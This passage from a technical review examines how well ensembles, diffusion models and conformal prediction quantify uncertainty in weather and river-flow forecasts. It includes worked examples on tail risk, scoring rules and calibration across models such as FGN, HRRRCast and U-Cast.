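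This is partly because the simulations are deterministic. Like the naval data in the 2017 experiments, they contain almost no noise that ensemble disagreement would miss. The comparison therefore tests how well a model estimates the size of its own errors, and gives little evidence of how well it would learn the scatter in river data. Even on this narrower task, Greenbury and colleagues found that the probabilistic models' coverage sometimes got worse during training while the CRPS loss on held-out data was still falling, so they used the interval score to choose which version of the network to keep.

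### Direct estimates that are still too narrow

A model that generates complete forecasts can still produce forecasts that vary too little. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion model that forecasts storms over the United States on a 6-kilometre grid. The ratio of its ensemble spread to its error averaged about 0.6. If the errors were normal, a 90% interval from such an ensemble would contain about 68% of outcomes.

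HRRRCast's ensemble members differ only in the random noise that starts the diffusion process. They all begin from the same estimate of the current weather, so the ensemble leaves out uncertainty about that estimate. Abdi and colleagues plan to vary the estimate and to add noise during sampling.

*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) reports a still lower ratio, about 0.43, for a model that predicts rain from radar images up to 100 minutes ahead. It combines a simple model of how rain drifts with a relative of flow matching that turns noise into a forecast in only four steps. If errors were normal, a 90% interval at that ratio would contain only about 52% of outcomes. The rank histogram was U-shaped, meaning that the truth too often fell below or above nearly all the members.

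The four large steps may be part of the cause. Nagashima and colleagues note that a network making one long jump from noise to data tends towards an average, as a point predictor trained with squared error does. They use several steps and an extra training term to counteract this tendency.

An ensemble of point predictors can have a similar spread-to-error ratio in easy conditions. Gallant and Wilson's river networks had errors about 2.1 times their spread at ordinary flows, a ratio of 0.48, which is worse than HRRRCast's but better than the rain model's. The comparison is loose because rain and rivers differ, but it does mean that a model's coverage needs checking even when the model is described as "generative" or "probabilistic".

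Quantile regression can also be miscalibrated, and Greenbury and colleagues cite recent tests in which it was. The pinball loss leads to the right quantile on the training data. If the network has partly memorised those data, its 5% and 95% outputs are too close to the training outcomes, and more than 10% of new outcomes fall outside the range between them.

Direct methods may also predict averages less accurately. Abdi and colleagues trained a second version of HRRRCast that outputs a single map. On most variables it had a lower RMSE than the average of ten generated maps, although it blurred storms badly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in some of their 2017 experiments. Someone who needs both a good average and a good distribution may want two models.

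### Why tails stay hard

Most of the evidence above concerns the middle of the distribution. A 90% interval gives the range where the outcome will usually fall, but a flood barrier also has to withstand floods above that range.

**There are few extreme cases to learn from.** In Gallant and Wilson's ten-year test period, flow exceeded the training record on only about two days per river. Many of those days belong to the same flood. A single river with 26 years of daily records has about nine or ten days above the 99.9% quantile, and a network has to learn from those few days how the quantile depends on rain, snow and season.

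**The assumed shape decides the rest.** Suppose a forecaster knows that a river exceeds 100 cubic metres per second on 10% of days and 200 on 1% of days, and wants the flow that it exceeds on one day in 10,000, roughly once in 27 years. The answer depends on how the tail continues:

| Assumed tail | Flow exceeded on 1 day in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 333 |
| Exponential (each further 100 divides the chance by ten) | 400 |
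| Power law (each doubling divides the chance by ten) | 800 |

All three are equally consistent with what the forecaster knows. Giving a network a normal output fixes the choice to the first row before any data are used, and a Student t output fixes it to something like the last. With samplers the choice is less visible, and it depends on the input noise and on how steeply the network's output changes with that noise.

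Assuming the wrong shape can also make predictions worse in the middle of the distribution, where data are plentiful. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues generated 100,000 training points that each lay on one of two curves, with equal probability. They trained five networks to predict a mean and a variance and merged the predictions into one normal distribution, which had an NLL of 0.81, compared with −0.79 for the true distribution. A more flexible model, which learns a score for every pair of input and outcome and converts the scores into a density, had an NLL of −0.65. More data and a flexible output can fix the shape in the middle, but not beyond the largest training outcome.

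**The scores barely register rare events.** Suppose a flood happens on one day in 1,000 and a forecaster says one in 10,000. Under the logarithmic score, which is harsher on this mistake than the CRPS, the forecaster loses on average

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

per day compared with the true forecast. Nearly all of the difference comes from the flood days, so it is very noisy from one year to the next. It would take about 10,800 independent days, or 30 years, for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. A forecast can thus be wrong by a factor of ten about floods for decades without a clear sign of it in the overall score.

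Results on heavy rain are consistent with this. HRRRCast beat the physics-based model it imitates at forecasting where light rain would fall, at every forecast length up to 48 hours. At the heaviest of the three rain levels tested, neither model was useful and the physics-based one was slightly ahead. HRRRCast also predicted storms less often than they occurred. In one American data set, Nagashima and colleagues improved detection of the heaviest rain by 59% over the best earlier method, but the forecast and the radar still agreed on only about 9% of the places where either showed such rain, up from 6%. Both studies merged their ensembles into a single map for these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about the forecast probabilities.

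### Scoring and checking the tail

Scoring a forecaster only on the days when an extreme happened rewards exaggeration. The imaginary river carries 80 on nine days out of ten and 280 on the tenth, so a forecaster who predicted 280 with certainty every day would get the best score on the flood days.

A threshold-weighted score avoids the problem by keeping every day and counting only the part of the forecast above a chosen threshold t. For the CRPS it is

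∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − I(z))² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and I(z) is 1 if the actual outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The result is the same as replacing every value below t with t and computing the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 200, three forecasts for the imaginary river score as follows:

| Forecast made every day | Ordinary day | Flood day | Average |
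|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 280 (correct) | 0.8 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| Never 280 | 0 | 80 | 8.0 |
| Always 280 | 80 | 0 | 72 |

The correct forecast has the best average score, although it is never the best on any single day. The weighted score is still a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't measure how good a forecast is below the threshold, so it should be reported with an ordinary score. It removes the influence of ordinary days, which matters when two models differ on those days, but the comparison still depends on the few days when the river was high.

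Calibration can also be checked in the tail, where it helps to assess how often extremes happen separately from how large they are. One can check frequency by adding up the forecast probabilities of exceeding a threshold t over many days and comparing the sum with the number of days that exceeded it. In the heavy-tailed example from the second section, this check would show that the normal forecast underestimates how often extremes occur, since its probabilities add up to 0.23 days beyond four standard deviations in ten years, when about 22 occur.

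To check the size, take only the outcomes y above t and calculate

u = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The value u is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast that lies above t. If the forecast's tail is correct, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tail is too light, they pile up near 1, because outcomes above t tend to be larger than the forecast predicts.

Both checks need many exceedances. If the forecast is right and the expected number of independent exceedances is ten, the actual count will often be anywhere from seven to thirteen. Pooling rivers gives a larger count, but one storm can flood several neighbouring rivers, so the pooled count contains less information than its size implies.

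### Conformal prediction

If a model's intervals have the wrong size, a forecaster can correct them using past errors. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee, and it works on any model, including a point-prediction ensemble whose spread is far too small. Greenbury and colleagues use the following version, for an interval that should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes:

1. Collect n calibration cases that the model did not train on.
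2. For each case, divide the size of the error by the model's own uncertainty estimate, such as the ensemble spread. Call the result the score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, use the prediction plus or minus q times the uncertainty estimate.

In the worked example from the second section, the noise had a standard deviation of 10 and the spread was 2. The scores for a 90% interval would give a q of about 8.4, which would widen the interval to the correct width of plus or minus 17. For quantile regression, the score is instead the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the predicted interval, counted as negative when the outcome is inside. Moving both ends outward by q, or inward if q is negative, adjusts the interval's width without forcing it to be symmetric.

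The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among all the scores, so the chance that it is one of the k smallest is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee requires no assumption about the model or the shape of the errors.

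It also shows where the method stops. Position k has to exist, so k can't be larger than n, and the highest coverage that n cases can certify is

n/(n + 1).

With 99 calibration cases, the highest coverage that a finite conformal interval can guarantee is 99%. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 cases, and with fewer the interval must be infinitely wide. Even the 99% interval depends only on the largest of the 99 scores. A forecaster can assume a shape for the tail of the scores and extrapolate, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption, as it does for any other model of the tail.

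Greenbury and colleagues tested the method on their long forecasts, using about 100 new simulations of each system for calibration. On three of the systems, coverage of the 90% intervals rose to 90–92% for both types of model, but the intervals became wider. For the quantum fluid, the typical corrected interval was 3.4 times as wide as the original for the CRPS-trained sampler and 5.9 times as wide for flow matching. At some points in the quantum fluid and chemical simulations, the interval was wider than the whole range of true values. Correcting a poor uncertainty estimate can therefore produce valid intervals that are too wide to use.

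They also tried smaller calibration sets. With as few as nine simulations, the smallest number that allows a 90% interval, average coverage was close to 90%. But compared with 100 simulations, the interval score was up to twice as bad on three systems and 8 to 24 times as bad on the chemicals.

### What average coverage leaves out

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases. Suppose a river ensemble's errors are twice its spread on 90% of days and four times its spread on the 10% with the highest predicted flow, similar to what Gallant and Wilson found. If the errors are normal, a single q of about 3.6 gives 90% coverage overall, but 93% on the ordinary days and 63% on the high-flow days.

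Results were similar for the simulated chemicals, which form six kinds of pattern. On new simulations, the CRPS-trained sampler's corrected 90% intervals contained all the outcomes for the gliders pattern and 69% for mazes. Each pattern had only eight test simulations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A partial remedy is to calibrate separately within groups that the forecaster can identify in advance, such as days with high predicted flow. Each group then has its own guarantee but less data for calibration. With 20 cases in a group, calibration can't guarantee an interval beyond about 95%.

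Conformal prediction can also give intervals with a poor shape. On the imaginary river, a forecast of 100 is wrong by 20 on ordinary days and by 180 on flood days. With a constant uncertainty estimate and plenty of calibration cases, the 80% interval runs from 80 to 120 and misses every flood. The 95% interval runs from −80 to 280, which includes negative flows. Both intervals have at least their nominal coverage. A better starting distribution would give a better interval, which is a reason to combine conformal prediction with direct estimation rather than replace direct estimation with it.

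### When conditions change

The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases, because the two are no longer exchangeable. If the errors are normal and become 50% larger after calibration, a 90% interval contains about 73% of outcomes. A change in the mix of cases can also lower coverage, even if the model performs the same on each kind. For example, if every new chemical simulation formed a maze, coverage would presumably fall to around the 69% that Greenbury and colleagues measured for mazes.

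A small change in coverage can matter a great deal in the tail. The rivers in Gallant and Wilson's study rose above the training period's 99.9th percentile 2.3 times as often in the test period as in the training period, yet a flood limit set at that level would still have had 99.8% coverage.

Models that estimate the distribution directly are no safer where they have no training data. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues trained two such models on points from a wave, leaving out the middle 30% of the input range, and tested them on the whole range. The true distribution had an NLL of −1.6, while five pooled networks with learned variances scored 36.4 and the model that can represent any shape scored 31.2. If the pooled networks did about as well as possible outside the gap, their average NLL inside it was around 125, the score a narrow normal forecast gets for an outcome about 16 standard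 deviations away. Calibration cases from outside the gap would not have revealed the problem.

A forecaster who learns each outcome soon afterwards can raise q after each miss and lower it slightly after each success. Over a long period, the share of misses then settles near the intended level, even if conditions change. This works well for errors that grow gradually but helps much less with a flood, because a long run of dry years lowers q, and the intervals may be at their narrowest when the river rises.

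## What an ensemble adds to models that already predict distributions

A network that outputs a distribution learns the scatter of outcomes from its training data. Training doesn't determine its variance output on an input unlike those data, so it may report a narrow distribution around a wrong average. Separately trained networks will often be wrong in different ways on such an input. The best argument for ensembles is that pooling the networks' distributions adds this disagreement to the scatter each network has learned.

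Suppose a storm brings more rain than any in a river's records. Four networks each predict the river's flow as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 cubic metres per second, and their means are 200, 260, 320 and 400. The town's barrier holds back flows up to 380. The network with the lowest mean puts the probability of a flow above 380 at about one in a billion. The pooled forecast, which averages the four probabilities, puts it at 19%. A forecaster who had trained only one network couldn't tell which of the four it resembled.

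Pooling helps only to the extent that the networks disagree. When Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues left a range of inputs out of the training data, five pooled networks with learned variances still gave far too little probability to the true outcomes in that range.

### How disagreement changes the tail

Suppose two members predict normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one with a mean of −1 and the other with a mean of 1. An outcome of 4 is three standard deviations above one mean and five above the other. The pooled chance of exceeding 4 is therefore

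½ × (0.00135 + 0.0000003) ≈ 0.07%.

A single normal distribution with the same standard deviation, centred on the average mean of 0, gives a probability of about 0.003%, roughly 21 times lower. Almost all of the pooled probability comes from the member with the higher mean.

The result depends on how the forecaster pools. Averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly did with language models, gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the wider tail disappears. The 2017 recipe's shortcut, one normal distribution with the mixture's mean and variance, overstates the tail instead. Its standard deviation is √2, and it gives a tail probability of 0.23%, about 3.5 times the mixture's.

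Members can also disagree about the variance. Suppose two members predict normal distributions with mean 0, one with a variance of 0.25 and the other 1.75. The pooled distribution has a variance of 1, the same as a standard normal distribution, but its chance of exceeding 4 is about 20 times higher. The spread of the means is zero, so it doesn't reflect this extra risk.

The effect shrinks when the disagreement is small relative to the noise. In the table, both standard deviations stay at 1 while the two means move closer together. Each entry is the probability of an outcome above the threshold under the mixture, divided by its probability under the single normal distribution.

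| Distance of each mean from the centre | Above 2 | Above 4 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 21 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

When members nearly agree, the shape of the distribution each one can output matters far more than the number of members. In the worked example from the second section, the noise had a standard deviation of 10 and the spread was 2, which corresponds to the row for 0.2. Pooling would make an outcome 40 above the average about a third more likely, while the heavy-tailed Student t distribution in that section made an error of that size about a hundred times more likely.

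### Pooling members that are already calibrated

Pooling can also make a forecast too wide. Let E be the members' average squared error, S the average variance that they state, and V the variance of their means. All three are averages over many forecasts. Pooling lowers the squared error by exactly V, as it did for the two river predictions of 104 and 108, but it raises the stated variance by V:

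actual squared error of the pool = E − V

stated variance of the pool = S + V.

The pool's predicted variance matches its squared error only if E − S = 2V, so the members must be overconfident before pooling. If each member is already calibrated, so that E = S, the pool's predicted variance is too large by 2V. For example, if E and S are both 100 and V is 25, the pool's predicted variance is 125 but its squared error is 75. With normal errors, its 90% intervals would contain about 97% of outcomes.

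This is consistent with the law of total variance. The law includes the variance of the means in the forecast variance, but it assumes that one of the members has the true relation and that the forecaster doesn't know which. In that case, a member picked at random has an expected squared error of S + 2V, where 2V is the average squared distance between two members' means. The members are then overconfident by exactly the amount that pooling corrects. Real members can be less overconfident, for example because each has learned part of its own error as noise.

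A forecaster should check calibration after pooling. Correcting each member separately and then pooling makes the forecast too wide again, while correcting the pooled forecast once removes the excess width on average. A pool that is too wide can still have a better proper score than its members, because its mean is more accurate than theirs.

### FGN: four networks and learned noise

FGN, the DeepMind weather model from the first section, combines learned noise with four separately trained networks. At each six-hour step, the network draws 32 new random numbers as noise and uses them to adjust its internal signals in the same way across the globe. Each draw therefore acts like a slightly altered version of the whole network. Alet and colleagues suggest this is why the forecast maps have realistic patterns, even though the CRPS used in training scores each place separately.

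Each forecast uses one of the four networks throughout, which preserves the differences between them. Suppose each network has its own small bias that shifts the forecast in the same direction at every step. Over the 60 steps of a 15-day forecast, the differences caused by these biases grow 60-fold. If the program picked a network at random for every step, the biases would partly cancel and the differences would grow only about eightfold.

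The full system had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. Its spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at all forecast lengths. Alet and colleagues also measured how useful the forecasts would be to someone deciding whether to prepare for a rare event. FGN was more useful than GenCast for wind speeds above the 99.99th percentile, and the two were equally useful for temperatures above that percentile.

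An appendix removes parts of the system to see what each one contributes.

| Version of FGN | Average CRPS gain over GenCast |
|---|---|
| One network of GenCast's size, trained only on single steps | 2.7% |
| The same, with further training on forecasts of up to eight steps | 4% |
| Four larger networks with shorter time steps, and the same further training | 6.5% |

A single network with learned noise accounts for most of the gain. The last row changes the size of the network, the number of networks and the length of the time step together, so the remaining 2.5 percentage points can't be credited to the ensemble alone. A separate comparison of cyclone track forecasts has the same limitation, because the larger size and the four networks were introduced together. The appendix doesn't report how wide a single network's forecasts were. FGN's results are good evidence that learned noise and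 an ensemble work well together, but they only weakly indicate how much the four networks add.

Training several networks also showed a risk of training only one. During development, one of the four produced several unstable forecasts. Alet and colleagues found the problem by checking the fine detail in its maps, then retrained that network from a new random start. Disagreement among the networks might have revealed the faulty one, but if it had been pooled with the others, it would have produced a quarter of the forecasts.

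### The 2026 cyclone model

The cyclone model that DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026 also uses functional generative networks (FGN), according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). Google's guide to the released models lists the cyclone models under WeatherNext 2, which has the FGN design. Neither source gives the number of separately trained networks in the cyclone model, so they confirm that it uses learned noise but not that it is an ensemble of four networks.

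The system now generates 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, up from 50 in 2025. Rare events are more likely to appear in the larger set. If the model gives a storm a one in 200 chance of intensifying rapidly, the probability that no scenario includes this is 78% with 50 scenarios and less than 1% with 1,000. But the extra scenarios only describe the model's own distribution more precisely. If the true chance is one in 20, 1,000 scenarios from the same network will still show rapid intensification about one time in 200. A separately trained network might give a different chance.

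### U-Cast: spread and CRPS can point in different directions

Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, built a weather forecaster whose ensemble costs much less to train. The method has three stages:

1. Train one network to make point predictions, using absolute error as the loss. For a single prediction, the absolute error equals the CRPS.
2. Switch to the CRPS for a short second phase of training. Dropout makes each forecast different.
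3. Repeat the second stage four times from the same starting network with different random seeds, and pool the results.

Dropout had a reputation in weather forecasting for producing too little spread. Rühling Cachay and colleagues attribute this to losses such as squared error, which don't reward spread, rather than to dropout itself. Their single network still had slightly too little spread, probably because its random variants share most of their weights and so make similar errors.

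Pooling four networks improved the spread-skill ratio, which rose above 0.85 for nearly all variables and forecast lengths. It also improved the CRPS almost everywhere, by up to 4%. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the CRPS fell from 20.3 to 19.6 one day ahead and from 256 to 253 ten days ahead. For one component of the surface wind, it improved by about 1%. The pooled model had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 93% of comparisons, and its average score was about the same as GenCast's.

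This pattern fits the algebra above, since the single network was overconfident and pooling widened the predicted distribution. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest that pooling mainly reduces random error and improves the calibration of the tails. Their comparison uses only the CRPS, which is barely sensitive to rare events, so their suggestion about the tails remains a conjecture.

When Rühling Cachay and colleagues replaced dropout with noise like FGN's, the spread generally came closer to the error, but the CRPS got significantly worse for forecasts of one to seven days. The lowest dropout rate they tried had the best spread, and all the rates had about the same CRPS.

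A forecast with the wrong spread can get a better CRPS than one with the right spread, because the CRPS also measures how accurate the average is. Suppose one forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 10, but its predicted standard deviation is only 8. Its average CRPS is 5.70. A second forecast, whose actual and predicted standard deviations are both 10.5, has a CRPS of 5.92, and lower is better. Understating the spread by a fifth raises the first forecast's CRPS by only about 1%, while the second forecast's slightly larger errors raise its CRPS by 5%. Anyone who relies on the intervals should therefore check their coverage, even for a model with the best CRPS.

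The four networks in U-Cast share the whole first stage, which takes about 85% of the compute for a single network. In the language-model measurements described earlier, disagreement between copies that shared that much training revealed about four-fifths less of their error. Those percentages may not hold for weather models, but fully separate networks would probably disagree more than U-Cast's do. The experiments compare one fine-tuned network with four, so they don't measure how much of the benefit of pooling is lost by sharing the first stage.

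### Could one larger model do the same?

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many parameters as one network, so some of its advantage may come from size. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet, and compared ensembles of four or five copies with single networks, many of them larger.

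Like Jain and Bates, they measured disagreement as the uncertainty of the pooled prediction minus the members' average uncertainty. They mainly measured uncertainty with 1 − Σ p_i² instead of entropy, where p_i is the probability of class i.

Abe and colleagues found, as others had, that ensemble members disagreed more on photographs from a different collection than on familiar ones. But the difference shrank to a few percentage points at most when they compared images on which the members were equally uncertain individually. Disagreement had risen because individual networks were less sure of unfamiliar images, and it added almost no further evidence that an image was unfamiliar. In their comparison, exact Bayesian inference, which weights every possible model by how plausible the data make it, does give extra variance on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore advise against treating ensemble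 members as true samples of the plausible models. FGN uses them this way, though Alet and colleagues call their use informal.

A larger network also improved the same predictions. An ensemble of four small networks and one wider network both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer) of 0.084 on familiar photographs and 0.210 on a shifted set. The two methods' improvements over one small network on each image had a correlation of 0.81 for the familiar photographs and 0.76 for the shifted ones, so disagreement between the small networks largely predicted where a bigger network would do better.

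Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better than single networks when the images change. Among single networks, the score on the original test set closely predicts the score on a shifted set. Ensembles followed the same pattern for accuracy, NLL, Brier score and one measure of calibration. An ensemble was more accurate on shifted images, but no more so than a single network with the same accuracy on the original test set would have been. Mixing different network designs in one ensemble didn't change this.

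These results weaken the claim that ensembles have a special ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they carry over less well to numerical predictions. A classifier's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so members that all give the same class a probability near 1 have little room to disagree. This probably explains part of the close link between the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement. Point estimates of river flow have no such limit, so four networks can each predict a standard deviation of 30 while their means differ by 200. Abe and colleagues didn't test numerical outcomes or tails. Their shifted photographs also showed the same kinds of object as the training images, which is a much milder change than a record flood.

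In most of the language-model comparisons described earlier, a larger single model also did better than an ensemble. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, because it isn't always easy to find a single network that matches an ensemble.

### What the extra training buys

The compute needed to train an ensemble depends on how much of the training its members repeat. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but also among the most computationally demanding methods. Each of FGN's four networks took 490 TPU-days to train (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips), or 1,960 in total. The same compute could have trained one network for about four times as long, or one several times as large, but Alet and colleagues don't report how either would compare with the ensemble.

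Training U-Cast on one Nvidia H200 chip takes 8.2 days for a single network and 11.8 for four, because only the second stage, which takes 1.2 days, is repeated for each network. The four-network ensemble takes 44% more chip time than one network and improves the CRPS by up to 4%. These totals are not comparable with FGN's, since U-Cast's grid has about 36 times fewer points. Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tried using extra compute to take four draws per training example instead of two, but the gains were only marginal.

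When the members are samplers, an ensemble takes no more compute to run than a single member. A forecast of 56 scenarios takes 56 runs whether the scenarios come from one network or from four networks of the same size, whereas a single network four times as large would need more compute for every run. An ensemble of networks that output a mean and a variance doesn't have this advantage, because one network needs one run and four networks need four.

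A forecaster with a long record of outcomes can instead recalibrate a single point predictor, which takes less compute. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow et al., 2026) compares several weather models on African rainfall after applying the same correction to each. The correction uses past forecasts and observed rainfall to turn each forecast into a calibrated distribution, assuming that a higher forecast means a greater chance of heavy rain. After correction, GraphCast, a single network trained on squared error, did about as well as FGN overall, but FGN was significantly better at longer forecast lengths, where a single smoothed forecast carries less information about the range of possible weather.

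GraphCast lacks both FGN's four networks and its learned noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the four networks. It does suggest that for short forecasts of familiar weather, past outcomes can provide much of the benefit of training several networks. They can't do so for a storm unlike any on record, where an ensemble has the most to add.
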